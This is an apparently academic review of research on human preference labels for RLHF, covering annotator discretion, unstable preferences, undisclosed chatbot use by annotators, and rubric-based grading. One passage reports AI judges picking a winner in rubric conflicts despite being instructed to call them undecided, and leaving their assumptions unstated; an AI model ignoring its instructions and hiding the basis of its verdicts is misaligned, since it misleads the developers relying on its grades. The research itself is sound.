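No guideline is long enough to cover every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often cases fall outside the guidelines. They use "discretion" much as lawyers do, to mean the room a judge has when laws conflict or don't settle the matter.

The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that gathered the public's views on how a chatbot should behave. They used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair, if either, fitted each principle better. They called a pair a consensus if at least one principle favored one response and none favored the other, a conflict if principles favored different responses, and a case of indifference if no principle favored either.

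In one conflict, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One response offered to help fix the résumé, which fitted the instruction "be helpful". The other asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things on it, which fitted "prioritize the common good". The annotator chose the second response, but the label doesn't record why.

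Buyl and colleagues applied the method to 2,354 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed either consensus or indifference.

For the conflicts, the researchers counted how often an annotator's choice agreed with each principle. They converted these counts into a priority score for each principle, using the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The scores give a ranking of principles for any annotator, human or machine, who makes enough choices. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of pairs of principles that each ranking puts in the opposite order from the human ranking. A random ranking would average 50%.

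| Who chose | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Opposite order, Anthropic data | Opposite order, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 29% | 14% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on their labels | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67% | 50% | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9% | 60% | 44% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 16% |
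| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 35% | 25% |

Buyl and colleagues seem too harsh in calling a choice against the consensus "arbitrary". The annotators had not been shown these 21 principles, and a single principle is enough to make a consensus. A response could win simply because it sounded less like professional advice, and an annotator might sensibly find it evasive. GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was, which explains its near-perfect score. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, annotators were picking the *worse* response. Some of the 29% must be error, but we can't tell how much from the labels.

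The wording of the question also matters. The PKU data include separate labels for which response was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles behind the overall preferences differed from the ranking behind the helpfulness labels on 26% of pairs, and from the ranking behind the safety labels on 32%. Both differences are larger than the gap between people and the reward models trained on their overall preferences.

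According to the table, those reward models learned much of the annotators' ranking, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama's ranking was 69% reversed before RLHF on the Anthropic data and 71% after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked the models to choose between two responses, whereas RLHF had trained them to write responses. Llama also went against the consensus more often than chance, so it may have had trouble with the test format.

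More rules would not remove discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts, and that narrowing them does the reverse. They would rather have annotators record their reasons and developers publish measurements of discretion with their datasets. A judge has to explain a decision, and a higher court can overturn it, but a preference label comes with no explanation and can affect millions of conversations as soon as the company releases the model.

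### What a dissenting label means

How much discretion annotators ought to have depends on why the company consults them. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority* to decide, because they represent the people the model will affect.

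One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Suppose the designers want it to answer. Seven of ten annotators prefer the response that names Joe Biden, and three prefer the refusal.

| Role of the annotators | What the three labels for refusal mean | What the company should do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Three people misread what the designers want | Correct them, or clarify the instructions |
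| Evidence about a fact | Almost nothing, since preferring silence is no reason to doubt who won | Check the answer against reliable sources |
| Evidence about public opinion | Perhaps 30% of the public would prefer a refusal | Keep the 30% as part of the result |
| Authority to decide | Three votes on the losing side, if the majority rules | Count them, even if the designers disagree |

The roles also call for different annotators and different checks. A company that wants annotators to extend its own judgment should hire people who agree with it, and golden labels are a good test of that. If it wants to know what the public thinks, it needs a representative group, and high agreement within the group doesn't indicate quality. If it wants to give annotators authority, it also needs a representative group, and it must be willing to be bound by the result.

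Mixing the roles in one pipeline causes problems. For example, the company might recruit a cross-section of the public, remove everyone who often disagrees with its researchers, and then take a majority vote. The three people who wanted a refusal may be removed before the vote. The company then treats the result as public support, although it mostly reflects the company's own hiring test. Coyne calls this self-defeat. If the company also tells the world that the public decided, it shifts responsibility for its own choice onto the public.

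Vague instructions can cause the same confusion inside a single batch of labels. One annotator may prefer a refusal because it sounds like company policy, and another because they think chatbots should stay out of politics, but the reward model gets the same label from both. Coyne sees this risk in the InstructGPT instructions, which ask for helpful, truthful and harmless responses without saying by whose standard. Annotators can each be sure what they are being asked and still interpret it differently, so the risk remains even though all 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear.

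Some of these roles can be combined coherently. If designers sincerely want the model to follow community standards, they should hire people who know those standards. Juries, similarly, have authority partly because people expect them to find the truth. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question, with evidence for drug doses, authority for political controversies, and mostly the designers' own judgment for tone. The public could then decide whether a chatbot should answer the question about who won the election, but not which answer is correct. Someone would still have to decide how much each process counts when they conflict, and Coyne admits that this raises the question of who should judge again.

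### The case for tight instructions

If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, detailed instructions and strict checks are good management. They can also be fairer to users, because when two people ask for the same thing, the answer shouldn't depend on which annotator happened to label a similar request.

The argument for clear rules is strongest for safety. Suppose one annotator in five sees nothing wrong with helping someone track an ex-partner's phone. If annotators follow their own views, refusal wins 80% of comparisons and scores 1.4 points higher than helping. If a clear rule leaves only slips and misreadings, say 2% of labels, the lead grows to 3.9 points, and a harmful answer would have to gain much more from being persuasive to outscore a refusal. Buyl and colleagues also argue that judging whether a response helps with something illegal takes less discretion than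 judging which of two responses is "safer".

Tight instructions also keep responsibility with the developer. Coyne notes that a company has some excuse for not overruling annotators if it treats them as independent experts or representatives, and that it may be better to leave the developer answerable for any harm. But a mistake in the instructions affects every label, as OpenAI's advice about humility may have done. Outsiders can catch such mistakes only if they can read the instructions. When a company keeps its instructions secret, someone who gets a strange refusal can't tell whether the company intended it.

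## Whether a quick choice records a stable preference

An annotator can see the whole conversation, understand the instructions and still have no preference to report. Developers who train a reward model on the labels assume that each click reflects a view the annotator holds and would probably still hold tomorrow. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt the same assumption about their respondents since the 1960s.

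### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave unrelated answers. On some issues, their answers looked like guesses. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators face the same pressure when they must choose between two equally good chatbot replies to "Hello."

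The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and build one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. That is why people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score. A typical case in labeling is a chatbot response that declines to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. An annotator thinking about fairness may find the response balanced, but on another day the same person may find it evasive. Both judgments are sincere, and each reflects something the annotator cares about, but a small change in the task could have produced the opposite label.

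Annotators can also have firm preferences but interpret the question differently. Suppose a user asks about a relative's diagnosis. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the response that explains the disease. Another takes it to mean comforting, and a third wants something the user can act on, such as a list of questions for the doctor. Each would choose the same way next week, so repeating the question would not expose the problem. Researchers have to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or look for items on which groups of people disagree unexpectedly.

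### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for these problems in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Most preference datasets can't be used for this because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice.

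To find near-repeats, the researchers used a small language model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. The threshold for PluriHarms is lower because its annotators never saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score changes in each dataset.

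| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

These rates overstate how inconsistent annotators were. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The responses in the other 71 pairs differed at least slightly, so one may have deserved a better score.

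The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt was a question about how a school records grades and the second was about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. If those cases are not counted as inconsistencies, the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

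The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent requests in different words. Annotators scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

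For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The scores within these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then read each case and decided what had probably gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
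| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not good: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 repeats because the scores differed, so the 57% figure can't be applied to preference labels in general. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent labels.

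The classification also depends heavily on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a real preference about the content. They could not imagine one about greetings or thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation, because PRISM's participants scored several models' opening responses side by side and might have given a plain greeting a low score next to a warmer one. Only four of the 44 cases concerned moral or political content, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

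Another difficulty is that both datasets contain scores, while most reward models learn from choices. Someone who uses the scale loosely might score every response 30 points lower on a bad day and still rank them in the same order.

### Inconsistent annotators and milder ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. If inconsistency were just random error, it should not push ratings in one direction. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

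Part of this link may come from the scale itself, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some of the annotators removed may also sincerely consider fewer things harmful. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so filtering probably would not disproportionately remove one political group, but it would still remove lenient views. Some verdicts were presumably close, and removing the same number of people at random would have changed a few of those too.

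The researchers didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether that would produce a better one. They reasonably argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently.

### Scores, choices and second thoughts

Developers generally collect choices because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data. Each annotator scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two people judged every item.

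Choices were no more reliable than scores. Two annotators agreed on 59% of items when they chose directly (kappa 0.40) and on 54% when the researchers inferred the choice from their scores (kappa 0.38).

Annotators' scores agreed with their own choices only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the annotator scored one response higher and chose the other. The items that caused strong disagreement were also mostly different in the two formats, so the format seems to influence which comparisons look difficult. But nobody did the same task twice, so some of these reversals may be ordinary changes of mind unrelated to the format.

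*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested how often people change their minds. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, compared responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so they knew what the user wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences. The difference between strong and slight preferences is what one would expect, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. InstructGPT's annotators, working on different material, agreed with *each other* about 73% of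 the time, slightly more often than these people agreed with their own earlier choices.

If someone picks their favorite with probability $p$ each time, independently, and never declares a tie, the chance that two of their choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.68 gives $p = 0.8$, so the result is compatible with people who have a real preference and express it four times out of five. It is equally compatible with a mixture of people, some of whom always make the same choice while others choose at random. A single label per person cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

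### What annotators read, and in what state

Annotators may choose quickly because a comparison is easy, not because they are careless. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each comparison. Annotators tended to agree less when they spent longer reading, probably because people spend longer on comparisons they find hard. They tended to agree more when they reread a response.

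Participants reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. They also tended to skip the later parts of responses. If annotators do this in ordinary labeling, a mistake in the last paragraph counts against a response less than the same mistake in the first. But participants had to read blurred text through a moving gap, which is hard work, and people may skip less when they can see the whole text.

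Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material may also change what annotators reward. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no evidence that it has happened to any model. Most of what researchers know about strain in this workforce comes from people who moderate harmful content. The same workers may also compare chatbot responses, and could carry the strain from one job to the other.

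The mathematics of the proposal is simple. If $s$ is an annotator's state and $P(s)$ is the share of labels that annotators give in that state, the reward model learns from the average

$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_s P(s)\,p_s(A \succ B)$$

Suppose annotators choose a thorough answer over a short one 60% of the time when they are fresh and 40% when they are exhausted. If they give a third of their labels while exhausted, the thorough answer wins 53% of comparisons, but if they give two-thirds, it wins only 47% and training favors the short answer. Testing whether exhaustion shifts choices this way would require records of breaks, workload and earlier tasks, which public datasets usually lack.

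### Judgments written by AI

Some annotators hand the judgment to a chatbot. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies had fired several contractors for doing this while working on OpenAI's models, and one contractor told him of seeing it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of his sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately takes anyone it catches off the project. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions.

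These accounts show that it happens but not how often. Earlier measurements cover online workers in general and vary widely. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites findings that 33 to 46% of workers used AI to summarize a text, and that nearly half continued secretly when researchers asked them not to. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific workers admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

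*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests that many workers occasionally use AI on their submissions but few do so often. The study compared the times of Prolific submissions with the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who agreed to share them. About 68% of these workers used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% used it on 2% or more of their submissions. A small share of workers produced a disproportionate share of the assisted submissions, and researchers paid for nearly all the assisted submissions.

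The figures conflict less than they seem to. Writing a summary is tedious and a chatbot does it well, so we would expect far more cheating on that task than across all the studies a person completes. People who share their chat histories may also have less to hide, and those histories would not show whether they used other chatbots. Preference labeling could fall anywhere between these estimates. Picking A or B takes one click, so annotators gain little by using AI for it, but companies often want a written justification too.

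Annotators who consult a chatbot may adopt its answer instead of making up their own minds. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by openly showing AI-generated labels to some of their 410 annotators in tasks that had several reasonable answers. Annotators followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. The suggestions also made them more confident, but not faster. An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot to save time has even less reason to overrule it.

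### What more labels would fix

More labels help when errors point in different directions. One of the equivalent PluriHarms pairs asked how to reverse-engineer an app, first as a security researcher and then as a student. The wording moved 22% of annotators' scores by more than 30 points, but some went up and others down, so the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% of annotators' scores moved that far, and the averages were 80 and 65. Hundreds more annotators would make both averages steadier but wouldn't close that gap, whether it comes from the wording or from a difference in meaning that the researchers missed.

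Like any random noise, non-attitudes shrink the score gap between responses, and they do so most on subjects where few people have an opinion. Suppose that annotators who have a view prefer the better response 80% of the time. If everyone has a view about style, the better-written response scores about 1.4 points higher in the reward model. If only half have a view about some ethical question and the rest choose at random, the ethically better response wins 65% of comparisons and scores only 0.6 points higher. A response that is worse ethically but better written could then get the higher overall score, however many labels the company buys.

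When annotators understand "helpful" in different ways, they are answering different questions, and collecting more labels gives a more precise average of those answers. That average depends on how many annotators with each understanding the company happened to hire. The effects of exhaustion average out if they vary from person to person, but they persist if long shifts push most annotators toward the same kind of answer.

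Undisclosed AI use can be worse than random clicking because many annotators may consult the same model. If people are evenly split between two responses, and a tenth of the labels come from a chatbot that always picks the longer one, that response wins 55% of comparisons and gains a lead of 0.2 in log-odds. The annotators who copied the chatbot would also agree with one another almost perfectly, so a company that judges quality by agreement could mistake them for its most reliable workers.

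## Splitting one judgment into separate criteria

Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can still agree on which response is kinder and which has more facts. This is one reason developers replace a single broad question with several narrow ones. Narrow questions also show what was wrong with a response. The drawback is that someone has to combine the answers into one judgment, usually someone other than the annotators.

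### Labels, rules, scores and rubrics

A simple version splits the judgment in two. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators said which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a second model, called a cost model, on the safety labels. They then trained the language model to

$$\text{maximize average reward} \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \text{average cost} \le d$$

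where the developer chooses the limit $d$. In practice, the computer maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and raises $\lambda$ whenever the average cost is over the limit.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels, 66.5% of safety labels and 61.7% of single overall preferences. If chance agreement is 50%, these are kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The paper reports that models trained on separate labels did better on both helpfulness and safety than models trained on single preferences.

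Annotators presumably disagreed about the single label partly because they disagreed about how much risk a useful answer is worth. Separate questions leave that decision to the developer, as with Anthropic's two datasets, and here the developer makes it by setting $d$. A limit on the average can also allow a few bad responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit.

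DeepMind divided the judgment more finely for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. The company wrote 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human and not giving medical advice. Annotators tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. A model trained on these judgments estimated how likely a response was to break each rule, and the researchers combined its estimates with ordinary preference scores. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset (2023), annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

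Many current projects grade responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria often written for a single task. Katya, the Mercor worker mentioned earlier, wrote such rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubrics in BigLaw Bench, a collection of 100 legal tasks owned by the company Harvey. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task and other experts reviewed it. A response earns points for things like structure and substance, and loses points for invented facts or irrelevant material. Another lawyer or an AI model then grades the responses, and developers can use the score as a reward in training. The grader may not know why the expert included an item.

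Judgments depend heavily on the quality of the list of criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced people judged 100 pairs of responses. They chose the better response 92% of the time when they used rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, where guessing would have given 50%.

Even a good rubric leaves borderline cases, such as whether a single "probably" counts as acknowledging uncertainty. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that an AI grader forced to answer yes or no makes its own value judgment, but the result looks as though it came directly from the rubric.

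### Who sets the weights

The usual way to recombine the scores is a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Here $s_1$ is the response's score on the first criterion and $w_1$ is that criterion's weight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the weights, using an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words.

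| Criterion | A | B | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total score** | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

Two graders could agree on all eight marks and still prefer different responses. Without weights, the rubric leaves the winner open.

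AI judges often pick a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact marks for 1,345 conflicts like this one. They instructed the models to call such cases undecided and not to go by which response won on more criteria. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, and it was always the one that won on more criteria.

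Models that reason before they answer broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But a model can't work out by reasoning how much weight to give each criterion if nobody has stated it. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol ordinary responses and no rule for trade-offs, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

According to *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), most methods that split a judgment into criteria combine the results through the AI judge's prompt or a fixed formula. Equal weighting is common but not neutral, because each quality's influence depends on how many items whoever wrote the list gave it. If six items concern completeness and one concerns tone, completeness counts six times as much as tone.

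Sometimes the weights hardly matter. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared speech samples on five qualities and also said which they preferred overall. A model with a fitted weight for each quality predicted the majority's overall choice 92.1% of the time, and an equal-weight sum did at least as well. My guess is that a sample that sounded better in one way usually sounded better in the others, so any sensible weights would have given the same winner. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where people agreed less, the equal-weight sum was right 82.6% of the time.

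### Agreeing on the parts but not on the whole

When two people prefer different responses, they may see different things in the responses or care about different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by asking seven people which response in each of 21 pairs was better, and then which had more of certain attributes, such as detail or humor. Two people agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time, but on the better response only 57.6% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

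The way the researchers chose the cases made a large gap likely. They picked the 21 pairs because AI judges had disagreed about them, wanted the differences between the responses to be easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes per pair. On two control pairs, everybody chose the same winner, and agreement on attributes was lower, at 84.7%. Participants gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced their answers about the attributes. The study shows that people can agree about the attributes of two responses and still disagree about which is better overall, but with seven people and 21 selected cases it can't show how often this happens.

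In a much larger test of AI judges, the same project had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two answers about working out at home. All 19 picked one answer as more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently picked the other as more insightful.

Across the collection, when two of these 19 models preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of attributes. That figure excludes any attribute on which either model had no clear answer or changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, which left only 22% of the attribute comparisons. When the researchers used one reading from each model instead, agreement fell to 69.5%. On that measure, across all pairs, models agreed about attributes (76.5%) no more often than about the preferred response (76.7%). Agreement was also lower for some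 of the attributes that matter most, such as accuracy. Models that preferred different responses agreed 64% of the time about which was more accurate, compared with 96% about which was more verbose.

Differences in weights seem to explain part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to the preference labels or other reference answers in each of 17 datasets. On held-out pairs, the models' average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. No single set of weights would have suited every dataset. Always choosing the more verbose response matched the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

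The fitted weights came from labels for whole responses, so a team that wants to learn what its annotators care about, instead of deciding for them, still has to ask some of them for an overall choice. It may not need many of these labels, since in tests on three of the datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256.

Pan and colleagues found that it matters a lot who grades the criteria, because people judge the criteria themselves differently and don't just weight them differently. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which each annotator judged two responses on several criteria and also chose one overall. They looked at pairs in which one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so that differences in weights couldn't change which response should win. An annotator's own criterion scores contradicted that annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of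 2,707 comparisons. With the average of other annotators' scores instead, the contradictions rose to 28.8%. Using a single other annotator's scores gave a similar rate.

This conflict is smaller than it looks, because MultiPref's criteria include helpfulness, which is almost as broad as an overall preference. People can agree about which response is longer and still disagree about which is more helpful. People who like a response overall also tend to give it higher marks on everything (the halo effect), which would help explain why annotators' own scores so rarely contradicted their choices. In either case, a project that gives the criteria to different people can't assume that the combined scores match what any one of them would have preferred.

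### When the majorities contradict each other

Combining criteria can go wrong even when no one has to choose weights for them. Suppose three annotators judge a response that is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

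Two of the three annotators call the response accurate and two call it safe, but two would also reject it. The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each annotator's own judgments are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) illustrates it with a court of three judges. Most find that there was a valid contract, and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable.

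A cleverer way of counting the votes would not solve the problem in general. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can do all of the following when the questions are logically connected like this:

- accept any consistent set of answers from each person
- treat everybody's answers equally
- decide each question only from the answers to that question, using the same method for all of them
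- always produce a complete and consistent set of group answers

A project has to give up at least one of these. Rubric scoring gives up the separate vote on acceptability and works out the verdict from the votes on accuracy and safety, so the response in the table passes even though most annotators would reject it. A project that asks only for an overall verdict would reject the response, but would not find out that the annotators objected to different things.

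Grandi shows that majority voting on every question is always consistent if each logical connection involves no more than two questions. One such connection is the rule that a response with instructions for making a bomb is unsafe. The rule that an accurate and safe response is acceptable involves three questions, so the majority answers can violate it.

How often splitting a judgment fails depends on how annotators' views are distributed. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a response accurate, 60% would call it safe, and the two judgments are independent. Then only 36% would call it both and accept it. With three annotators, there is about a 12% chance that a majority calls the response accurate and a majority calls it safe, but no majority accepts it. With 101 annotators, the chance is about 96%, because a larger group reflects the underlying percentages more reliably. If both figures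 are 90% instead of 60%, then 81% would accept the response, and the contradiction occurs about 4% of the time with three annotators and practically never with 101. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) proves a more general result. As the group grows, the worst-case risk either shrinks toward zero or stays substantial, depending on the range of views in the group.

A project can at least notice the problem if the same person answers both questions. If one group grades accuracy and another grades safety, nobody records how many people would approve the response on both. With 60% approval on each criterion, that share could be as low as 20%, if the objectors are all different people, or as high as 60%, if they are the same people, and the labels would look identical either way. Hiring more graders would make both 60% figures more precise but wouldn't narrow that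 range.

### When splitting helps

The problems described so far come from recombining the answers. Splitting can still help people judge, especially when one person sees all the parts and makes the final choice. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to break two long responses into short claims. It fades the less relevant claims and links similar ones across the two responses. Annotators can still read the full text and still choose one response overall.

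The researchers tested the interface with 160 people, each of whom made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the single label on each comparison in Anthropic's helpfulness data, rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took about 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who were sometimes unsure, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. Some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the labels, and the study used only ten different comparisons. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that it could tempt people to skip reading the responses as a whole.

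Splitting can also make a definition clearer. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) needed labels for hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot, ten annotators were asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). The researchers then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed those groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. With these two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in one round and 0.43 in a larger one.

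The improvement can't all be credited to the second question, because the later annotators were different people. The researchers had also removed two of the eight they recruited, one for failing attention checks and the other for rarely agreeing with the rest. But splitting the judgment did show where annotators still disagreed. They agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy than about whether it was hostile.

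Hakimi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 both versions of the task. It labeled 30.2% of 25,974 comments as anti-immigrant with one question and 21.8% with two. Its average agreement with people across topics rose from 74% to 79%. This comparison is also flawed, because the one-question prompt explicitly counted opposition to immigration policies and calls for stricter borders as anti-immigrant. Some of the improvement may come from a better definition rather than from the split.

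Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better labels either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI model rewrite the criteria that five AI judges disagreed about most. On a collection of text summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but they came no closer to agreeing with human annotators.

Whether splitting helps can depend on what is split. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked AI judges whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. Others split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. A third group judged the answer as a whole. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on three sets of questions.

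| What the judge had to detect | Split the answer | Split the reference | Judged as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Missing parts of a longer answer (ASQA) | 56.5% | 93.3% | 72.0% |
| Missing items in a list (QAMPARI) | 92.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A judge who checks an answer claim by claim may never notice what it left out, because a missing fact isn't on the list of claims. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge a list of what the answer should include. The other models showed the same pattern on ASQA. But Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting reference answers in half, which favors a judge who looks for missing pieces. When Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and was more forgiving about omissions, splitting the answer performed best by a small margin and splitting the reference performed worst.

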